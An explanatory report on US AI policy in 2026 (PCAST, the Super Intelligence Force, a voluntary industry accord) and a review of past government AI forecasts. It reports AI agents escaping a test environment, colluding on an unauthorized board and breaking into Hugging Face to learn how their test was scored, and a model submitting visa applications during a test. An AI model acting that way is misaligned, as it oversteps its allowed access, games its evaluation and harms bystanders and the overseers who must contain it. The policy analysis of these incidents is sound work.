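Trump re-established PCAST on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. In Executive Order 14177 he set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and promised to bring together people from universities, industry and government. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), issued the same day, repeated the promise.

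The order requires PCAST to meet regularly, but Trump announced no outside members for 14 months. Representative Valerie Foushee complained in a letter that no recent public record showed who was on the panel or what it had done. The administration's account of its 2025 scientific achievements did not mention PCAST.

When Trump named 13 members to PCAST on 25 March 2026, the panel's purpose was mainly to speed AI up. David Sacks, one of the two co-chairs, wrote in a post that day that the panel would make recommendations to ensure that America won in AI. The other co-chair, OSTP director Michael Kratsios, wrote that it would study what new technologies meant for American workers (Taylor 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Sacks told Fox Business that the president wanted "to keep the pedal to the metal on everything tech" (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*).

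Trump left Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead two of the main AI developers, off the panel (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). In May he added Pam Bondi, whom he had removed as attorney general the month before. According to *Trump appoints former Attorney General Bondi to White House AI panel* (Guldogan, 2026), her job was to help coordinate between federal officials and the technology leaders on the panel.

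### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an AI-testing nonprofit, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. This looks like a large and damaging case of reward hacking.

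OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. CNA reported that in some cases the companies did so only after independent researchers had found out. In 2016 the government's advisers had relied on companies to report their own milestones, and these delays show the weakness of that approach. If an agent finds a security flaw in widely used software and the agent's developer keeps quiet for six weeks, everyone else who uses the software has six weeks less to fix it.

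### The accord of 29 September

Trump invited AI executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for his AI company, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, which lists the signers, the accord seemed to have no legal force. Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI, even though some industry leaders had recently asked for it.

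In the one-page accord, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including their own tests, an audit by an outside firm and a review by each company's board. They also promised to meet regularly to agree on good safety practices. Trump called these commitments "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

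Officials think the audits could have more legal effect than the accord itself. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that they believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious implications under securities law. If an auditor warns a company's directors that a model is unsafe, and the company tells investors that it is safe, shareholders who lose money could sue and regulators could investigate. This gives directors a reason to act on the warning, but it protects investors better than it protects anyone else. Bystanders, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's test, usually have to rely on other laws.

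### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Kratsios, the science adviser, is not among the four leaders.

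Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. Clayton also became the president's main AI official, a role Sacks had given up when his time as a special government employee ran out.

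The members disagree about oversight. Curi found that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some government review of new models, while Sacks and Michael worried that new rules would slow development and reduce competition. The split has little to do with whether AI might destroy humanity, because officials who find that implausible can still want models tested for other dangers, such as the ability to shut down a power station. Bessent, for example, called industry leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

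### The charter and what the force may recommend

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to report, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, the report is due on 12 February 2027. The task force can extend its work if necessary, or a government agency can take over its functions.

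Under the charter, the task force must assess the risks and opportunities of AI and what responsibility the federal government should have for it. It must also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under existing legal powers. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that industry would remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. The task force may also consider steps for Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Kupor suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several existing agencies.

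Kupor's main argument against a new law is that AI changes too fast, so Congress would be acting on "a static set of knowledge" and the rules would soon have unintended effects. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules such as Joe Biden's computing thresholds, which needed regular revision as companies learned to train models more efficiently. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to report a break-in within three days, because that rule would work the same way whatever the model's design.

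Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared the force's approach to finance, where the commission and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. But those regulators can inspect and punish firms that measure risk badly, and the accord gives the force no such power over AI companies.

Kupor sounded tougher on 12 October, when he said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. According to MeriTalk, he wanted officials to be able to check the auditors' findings and take companies to court under existing laws, including product liability law. He opposed a general slowdown because foreign rivals would keep going.

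The force also gave its own members work to do at the first meeting:

- Michael would build a system through which AI laboratories warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would lead a working group on the accord.
- A new committee would coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection between the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies.

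The force's leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated", but they did not say what they would do to a company that ignored the warning. The force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### The three areas of the PCAST report

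The task force commissioned PCAST's report at the same meeting. According to a Bloomberg story carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the White House listed three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The White House does not appear to have published definitions of these areas, so PCAST may have to decide what each one includes.

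**Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.** Critical infrastructure means the services a country can't do without, such as banking, energy and emergency services. PCAST would have to consider criminals and foreign governments that use AI to attack these services, as well as AI agents that attack them without being told to. Cost matters as much as skill. A typical run in the British government's test of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try to break into a thousand hospitals for $168,000, although real hospitals might have people watching for intruders.

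The area also includes the cryptography that keeps messages and payments private. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They voluntarily told the US government before telling the public, which was the kind of early warning the force wanted. On 3 December the White House repeated the government's view that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. PCAST could usefully advise on how quickly banks and power companies should switch to newer methods.

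**Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** A technology is dual-use if people can use the same knowledge to help or to harm. For example, people can use an AI program that designs proteins to find a new medicine or disguise a toxin. PCAST needs to know how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Suppose 2% of untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 10% can do it with a chatbot. The chatbot makes success five times as likely, though most people still fail. Its fluent answers about viruses would be much less worrying if its users did no better than people with a search engine.

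PCAST could also return to the screening of synthetic DNA orders, since OSTP missed its 2025 deadline for a new framework. OSTP's director co-chairs PCAST, so the panel's recommendation might speed up the work.

**Model control and accountability.** Control presumably means whether a developer can keep a model within the limits people set, and accountability means who is responsible when the developer fails to. The best guide to what officials mean is a commitment they later agreed on with the accord's signers, to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The break-in at Hugging Face and the visa applications are both examples of such access.

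Those two incidents show that developers can fail to contain agents during tests, but not that agents would resist being shut down or behave the same way in ordinary use. This assignment goes further than PCAST's 2024 report, which treated AI as an assistant to scientists. To answer seriously, PCAST would have to explain how developers should confine an agent, how outsiders could check that the method works, and who pays if it doesn't.

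### No request for a timeline

The White House does not appear to have asked PCAST or the task force when general AI might arrive. The administration uses "super intelligence", the term in the task force's name, simply to mean AI.

PCAST can assess most cyber and biological risks by testing existing models, but assessing control depends more on what future models will be able to do. If the length of software task that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the trend METR measured, agents will handle tasks about 3.3 times as long after a year. An auditor who approved a company's controls in January 2027 would have checked them against agents much less able to work alone than those the company might be running a year later. PCAST therefore can't say how often companies should be audited without some view of how fast AI will improve, even if it never gives a date for general AI.

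In December 2025 Congress asked for something closer to a forecast. It told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must meet every quarter, assess "AI trajectories" and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). That is twelve days before the task force's report is due. If the Pentagon shares its findings early, the task force could use them to judge how long its recommendations will remain adequate. Otherwise the president could receive one report on where AI is heading and another on its risks, from groups that had not compared their assumptions.

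### The cancelled meeting

PCAST was due to meet on Friday 6 November, three days after the midterm elections. According to the meeting notice, PCAST would advise the new task force. The Energy Department, which administers the panel, called the meeting off and listed 13 November as the new date on its website. It then withdrew that date by email, according to *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026). No later date appears to be public.

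CNA reported that the White House did not immediately answer a question about the reason. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked the decision to the elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Technology shares had also fallen sharply the day before, so officials may not have wanted to gather the heads of Nvidia and Meta in front of reporters, though this is only a guess. The second date may have been withdrawn simply because the government normally has to announce PCAST's meetings 15 days ahead and 13 November was only a week away.

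Under the notice rule, the government has to announce an ordinary public meeting by 28 January if PCAST wants to approve its report there by 12 February. The White House has not published a separate deadline for PCAST, but the report would be most useful to the task force if it arrived before the task force finished its own. In 2023 and 2024, an established PCAST working group took nearly six months to produce a report on AI in science, an easier subject for its members. PCAST could set up a group to write a draft in private, and it may already have done so.

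### Incident reports and the accord's deadlines

The task force kept working without PCAST. On 12 November its members discussed how to get banks, power companies and other essential businesses to report cyberattacks that use AI. A company that admits to a weakness may face lawsuits from customers, so the members considered protecting companies that report attacks from legal consequences. This would probably produce more reports, but if the protection covered the weakness itself as well as the act of reporting it, companies would have less reason to fix their systems. A 2015 law that protects businesses when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

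At the same meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. The task force then met the six companies behind the accord on 3 December and set dates for some of their promises, which CNA listed. The table also includes the two government reports due at about the same time.

| Date | Who must act | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The accord's signers | An internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and a public process for introducing controls |
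| 31 January 2027 | The accord's signers | Minimum standards for internal controls, and a first review of compliance by independent board members |
| 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | A report to Congress |
| 12 February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force | Its report, 120 days after it adopted the charter |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But if a company hires one on the last day of December, the auditor has only a month before the board's review. In that time the auditor can confirm that controls exist, but will have trouble showing that they work. The companies also agreed only to "aim" for the January board review.

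By the time the task force reports, Democrats will control Congress. They plan bills that would require independent tests of advanced AI and settle when companies are liable for harm, though Trump could veto them. The task force's recommendations will matter more if they give both sides something to agree on, such as a duty to report incidents.

### Who would write the advice

The table sorts the 13 members of March 2026 by their main job, using Taylor's list. It leaves out Bondi and the two co-chairs.

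| Main occupation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 7 | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies), Jacob DeWitte (Oklo, nuclear power), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems), Fred Ehrsam (a neurotechnology start-up) |
| Other current or former company leaders | 4 | Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), Sergey Brin (formerly of Alphabet, Google's parent), David Friedberg (formerly of The Climate Corporation) |
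| Investors | 1 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| University scientists | 1 | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but they usually chose heads of research. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on PCAST were university scientists and only two were chief executives. At least nine of the 2026 members are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*.

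At least four members have close ties to companies that signed the accord. Zuckerberg and Huang signed it themselves, and Brin co-founded Google. Andreessen has sat on Meta's board since 2008, and his firm has invested in OpenAI and in Musk's xAI. These four members could advise the president on whether the companies' promises are enough. Su, Dell, Ellison and Catz come from companies that did not sign but sell the chips, servers or computing services that AI developers need.

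As co-chair of PCAST, Sacks helps lead the panel that writes the report, and as an outside participant in the task force, he can help decide what to do with it. He called general AI "overhyped" in 2025 and is wary of new regulation. His double role could help PCAST answer the questions the task force has, but it also gives him two chances to soften a finding he dislikes.

### The case for a panel of executives

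These members know things that outside scientists can't easily learn. The head of a company that trains AI models can find out how often its agents leave a test environment, what it would cost to prevent this, and which safety checks its engineers skip when rushed. Nvidia's chief executive knows who is buying chips and what they plan to do with them. These members can also tell the president that a proposed rule is unworkable before an agency spends a year writing it.

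Several members also have strong technical records. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) notes that Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering and that Martinis has won a Nobel Prize. The president may also listen to members he knows and respects when he would not listen to a professor. If Huang and Zuckerberg told Trump that AI companies needed mandatory tests, he would find it hard to dismiss the advice as hostile to industry.

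But the government already hears from these companies. Officials met Meta, Google and Nvidia on 3 December to discuss the accord, and the task force has promised to consult developers throughout its work. The government lacks advice from people who understand the technology and have no stake in the answer, and a panel of executives, however knowledgeable, is poorly placed to provide it.

### The case against it

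Members may be too lenient toward their own companies. For example, requiring outside tests before each release would cost Meta money, and Zuckerberg would help decide whether to recommend them. Members could also be too harsh on their rivals. The two incidents that most concern the task force involved OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company has an executive among the 13. A strict rule on AI agents might hurt those companies more than Meta or Google, so even a tough report would not prove that its authors were independent.

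Judging by their jobs, none of the panel's 13 members is mainly a specialist in cybersecurity, infectious disease or AI safety, the subjects of the report. PCAST can fill these gaps with technical advisory groups, which the 2025 order lets it set up. Its 2023 working group consulted 21 people, including specialists from outside the industry. A similar group that included hospital security staff, virologists and academic AI researchers would make the report more credible if PCAST published their names and recommendations.

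### What the conflict-of-interest rules require

The 2025 order contains no conflict-of-interest rule for PCAST's members, so general ethics law applies. How that law affects a member depends on whether they serve as a special government employee or as an industry representative. The order allows for both "distinguished individuals and representatives", and the White House does not appear to have said in which capacity members serve.

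Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars special government employees from working on a particular matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's. Representatives are exempt. For advisory panels, the ethics rules make an exception when a matter affects a whole industry and the member's only stake in it is their job. The exception does not cover shares in the employer, and Zuckerberg and Huang own many billions of dollars' worth. The official who appoints a member can waive the ban in writing after deciding that the government's need for the member outweighs the conflict. The ban may not apply to very general advice, since a broad statement about AI policy is not a "particular matter".

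All 13 members could therefore take part in the whole report without breaking the law. They could also sit out the sections that affect their companies, but this would be hard to arrange. If Andreessen and the seven members from Meta, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle withdrew, five would remain. Two of those five head energy companies that could sell power to data centers, and only Martinis is from a university.

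## How the official forecasts compare with what happened

The US government's advisers have made forecasts about AI for ten years, long enough to check many of them. General AI does not appear to have arrived, and the best-known forecast about it still has almost ten years to run. But AI has passed two of the three kinds of milestone the National Science and Technology Council described in 2016, and some of the harms the council expected from specialized AI have come from general-purpose models instead. Two studies for the defense establishment, from 2017 and 2021, had a similar outlook to the White House's.

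### Two studies for the defense establishment

JASON is a group of scientists, many of them academics, who study technical problems for the US government. In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked the group to explain recent advances in AI and how they might relate to general AI. The office asked because its robots worked reasonably well in structured settings but coped badly with the uncertain ones that mattered most to the military, and officials thought general AI would do better.

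The group heard unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and none about systems that the Pentagon was already developing. It finished JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) in January, three months after the White House report came out. An appendix gives the group's answers to the Pentagon's questions:

- Had researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge of all kinds? Generally not, because progress was still specific to each field.
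- Could machines reason and plan in large, uncertain settings? They could in a few, such as city driving, but not because anyone had given them elements of general intelligence.
- Did scientists understand human social thinking well enough to design machines that people would trust? No.
- Could anyone verify that AI agents would do what people wanted? The methods for this were immature.

JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI and expected deep learning to affect the field "only modestly". The group advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI modest and to concentrate on AI that helps people do their jobs. JASON does not appear to have predicted a date for general AI.

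Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense act for 2019. Congress and the executive branch chose its 15 members, who were technologists, executives, academics and security specialists. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The members' legal task was to recommend how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, so they started from the view that the country needed more of it. According to its 2021 *Final Report*, the commission debated in public for about 15 hours, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment and reached its conclusions by consensus.

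*AI in Context*, a background chapter by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, discussed general AI as one of several directions for research. The commissioners wrote that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" and that even the most capable systems lacked common sense. This was a fair description of most AI in 2021, but like JASON's answers, it described the present. It did not estimate how long these limits would last.

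### What can be judged so far

John Holdren and Megan Smith's forecast of "very unlikely" covers the 20 years to October 2036, so nobody can yet say whether they were right. The council's forecast of "at least decades" covers at least as long a period.

The outcome in 2036 will be evidence about the council's forecast but won't prove it right or wrong, because the forecast was a probability. Suppose "very unlikely" meant a 5% chance of general AI by then. A straight line through the results of the survey that the council cited gives about 41%. If general AI arrives by 2036, that outcome will have been about eight times as likely on the survey's figure as on the council's, which would be strong evidence against the council's forecast. If it doesn't, the outcome will have been only 1.6 times as likely on the council's figure (95% against 59%), which would be weak evidence for the forecast.

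The advisers' reasons are easier to check. The main one, given in Holdren and Smith's letter, was that each application needed its own methods. Chatbots disproved it only about six years later. JASON's view that deep learning would have only a modest effect on general AI also looks wrong, since the broadest AI systems of 2026 are all deep learning models. But Holdren and Smith's letter also said, correctly, that machines would match and then exceed people "on more and more tasks".

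### The three kinds of milestone

No robot appears able to do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person, so AI has missed the clearest of the 2016 milestones. Robots have improved, especially in factories. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind described a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate would be too low for housecleaning. If cleaning a house takes 50 actions and a robot succeeds at each 96% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of finishing without a mistake. Many mistakes would be harmless, such as dropping a sponge, but others would break a lamp or flood a bathroom.

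General-purpose language models can now control a robot too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

That test is better evidence for another of the milestones, a single method that can do what used to take several. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council quoted an investor's list of five problems in AI: logical reasoning, representing knowledge, planning and navigation, language, and perception. Researchers used different techniques for each. Today one language model can prove a theorem, summarize a contract, describe a photograph and steer a simulated robot, though not equally well. AI has met this milestone on any reasonable reading. JASON expected deep learning to become one component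 of more complicated hybrid systems. This was partly right, because chatbots also use search engines and calculators, but the language model handles most of each task.

The remaining milestone was transfer between tasks. A limited form existed in 2017, when JASON described how engineers could take a network trained on ordinary pictures, keep most of it fixed, and retrain only the last few layers to recognize something new. Language models go much further, and people can now ask a chatbot for the council's examples, such as Chinese-to-French translation and Russian poetry, with no retraining.

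It is debatable how much of this is transfer, because developers train chatbots on text in all those languages, including many Russian poems. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a better test, since no training data contains the answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The problem is one of seven for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, had given such a breakthrough only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from doubt that skill at problems with known answers would carry over to new ones. It did carry over, so AI has met this milestone too, at least in mathematics.

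The council set no threshold for either milestone, so nobody can say exactly when AI passed them. An official using a loose standard could have judged that AI had passed both in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Even under a strict standard, this would have been hard to deny for long after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Recognizing the milestones at either point would have given the government several years' warning before AI agents started breaking into other companies' computers.

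### Current forecasts of general AI

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It defines this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

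Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that 80% from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

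Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then extended several trends to estimate when AI would become a superhuman researcher. The steady improvement in models' "research taste", or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gave a date of about July or September 2027. The growth in developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the dates than it seems.

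In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on the institute's panel gave much later dates. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

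| What has to happen | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks (White House definition) | Very unlikely before October 2036 | October 2016 |
| AI beats 90% of professionals at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
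| A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the gap arises because the groups are forecasting different events. AI could surpass people at AI research while still being a poor accountant or teacher, so a superhuman AI researcher should arrive first. Much of AI research is done in software, where a computer can quickly check the results. The institute's panel is forecasting an event that requires AI to cover every office occupation, a product that anyone can buy, and a fall in prices. Most of the panel's members must also agree that all this has happened.

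The two groups must also disagree about how quickly AI will improve once it does most AI research, because their different definitions don't fully explain the gap between their forecasts. The AI Futures Project is forecasting a more skilled AI, one that beats top experts at virtually all tasks rather than one that beats 90% of professionals, yet it gives roughly even odds that this AI will arrive more than 20 years before the panel's median date. In addition, the panel answered in the spring, six months before METR finished its work at Anthropic.

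The panel's figures are closer to the 2016 advisers' forecast than the AI Futures Project's are. The panel put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80% and, if it does come by then, the chance of its coming by 2039 at 25%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and somewhat less by October 2036. Someone who trusts the panel could still call general AI by 2036 unlikely, but not "very unlikely". On the AI Futures Project's figures, general AI would probably arrive more than eight years before October 2036, proving the council wrong.

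The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also open to doubt, partly because its dates have moved a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had just pushed superintelligence back to 2034. In the spring, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, changed his forecast of when a company would rather lay off all its programmers than give up AI for programming. He moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

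Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: researchers choose test problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks at work than the tests would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less, while the AI Futures Project relied mainly on Anthropic. Both could be right about the companies they studied. A government evaluator with access to all three companies could find out whether Anthropic's speedup is unusual or only looks unusual on easily measured tasks.

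### Who came closest since 2025

Most of these forecasts are about dates still years away, but Todd scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. It would have been reasonable for a president to expect what company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

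The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. If the September solution is confirmed, that estimate was about 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict such a breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, four years after the commission he led had described AI as narrow, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

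Todd's evidence comes mostly from tests and company revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. Forecasters who expected little effect on economic output or employment by now were right. The record therefore shows that people underestimated what AI could do, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they underestimated how soon it would change ordinary life.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council thought automated cars would have great difficulty matching the safety of human drivers. JASON was more optimistic three months later, writing that self-driving vehicles were "limited less by technology than by policy". But in the same study it expected the Pentagon to need at least a decade of difficult work on its own driverless vehicles, and said performance on public roads was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions.

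The decade was the better estimate. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reported that the company's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Injuries are a more useful measure than deaths because human drivers would cause only two or three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison. That estimate assumes about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive, but the difference is large.

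The remaining failures closely resemble those the advisers described. The council had written that a car must handle many kinds of rare situations, and JASON gave the example of a road with recent construction, where a car has to work out which lane markings are out of date. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It had also issued two recalls by the end of the month, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

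The warning was right, and the 2016 policy of regulating products that use AI has mostly worked. When self-driving cars failed, a state regulator could take them off the freeways without first deciding how to regulate AI in general.

### Cyber attacks, unfair decisions and jobs

The council was also right that AI would become important in both cyber attack and defense. It mainly hoped AI would make defense cheaper, but attack has become cheap as well, as the British government's $168 test runs showed. In 2016 the leading examples were programs built to find software flaws. The most capable AI systems for attack in 2026 are general-purpose models that also write essays and solve equations, so a regulator who watched only for specialized hacking programs would have missed them.

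The advisers correctly described how AI would lead to unfair decisions, as Amazon's abandoned hiring program later showed. This was an easier forecast than most, because reporters had already found apparent racial bias in software that courts used. Nobody seems to have counted such cases since, so it is hard to say whether the problem has grown.

General-purpose models have made one of the council's remedies, auditing training data, less effective. If an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, the training data contains no record of the company's past hiring for an auditor to examine. The auditor can still submit fictional applicants who differ only in sex or age, which the council also recommended.

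The forecasts about jobs have been less accurate. In 2016 the White House expected AI to threaten mainly low- and medium-skill jobs, and to affect drivers before housecleaners. It was right about the order, since driverless taxis have arrived and cleaning robots have not. But it also expected people to keep an advantage in creative work and general knowledge. AI has since advanced fastest in programming, mathematics and writing, which are often well paid, while work that requires dexterity has been harder to automate.

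According to Todd, neither group has since had large job losses. Jason Furman, then head of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said in July 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]", because productivity was growing too slowly. The evidence so far fits his view better than the estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk within ten or twenty years, though up to seven years of that period remain.

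### What the two categories missed

Officials in 2016 left specialized AI to the agencies that regulated each product, and treated general AI and the danger of losing control of it as concerns for the future. The chatbots and AI agents that came later are broader than specialized AI but fall short of general AI.

AI agents have already posed a danger that the advisers associated with general AI. JASON distinguished machines that set their own goals from those that don't, such as a military drone, which may follow complicated rules without a pilot. It wrote that machines like the drone were "not even a small step" toward general AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were neither like the drone nor general AI. Hundreds of them worked together to find out how their test was scored, though nobody had told them to, and none was as capable as a person across the full range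 of cognitive tasks.

The advisers' concerns about reliability stayed relevant longer than their categories because they applied to any system that learns from data. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that developers usually can't give a simple explanation of why a trained model works, and that even the best models fail in unpredictable ways. JASON compared AI to older kinds of engineering, which began as crafts, became commercial and only later developed dependable methods. It thought deep learning was early in the commercial stage. In 2025 the White House was still asking for research into how to control models and explain their answers.

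### Why the forecasts went wrong

One explanation is that officials relied too heavily on expert consensus. The council's consensus obscured how widely estimates varied, from 2030 to centuries ahead. The official bodies were also less independent of one another than they appeared. In 2016, a panel of prominent researchers organized by Stanford University found that AI posed no imminent threat to humanity. JASON quoted this finding to support its own view, and the council also cited the panel's work. William Press, who helped write the panel's report, later sat on Joe Biden's PCAST when it put the full replacement of human workers in the "far future".

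Experts have been more accurate than the public and superforecasters since 2025, so ignoring them would have made the forecasts worse. The bigger mistake was reporting a single view. If Holdren and Smith had written that some experts expected general AI by 2030 and others thought it would never arrive, a president would have had more reason to prepare for it to arrive early.

Past disappointments help explain why the forecasts about general AI tended to be too pessimistic about timing. Herbert Simon's failed prediction about chess was a good reason for caution in 2016, as were decades of failed attempts to broaden specialized programs. But those attempts used far less data and computing power. Todd made a milder version of the same mistake in early 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster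 trend continued. Past disappointments don't explain every error, since JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars, which also had a long history of disappointments.

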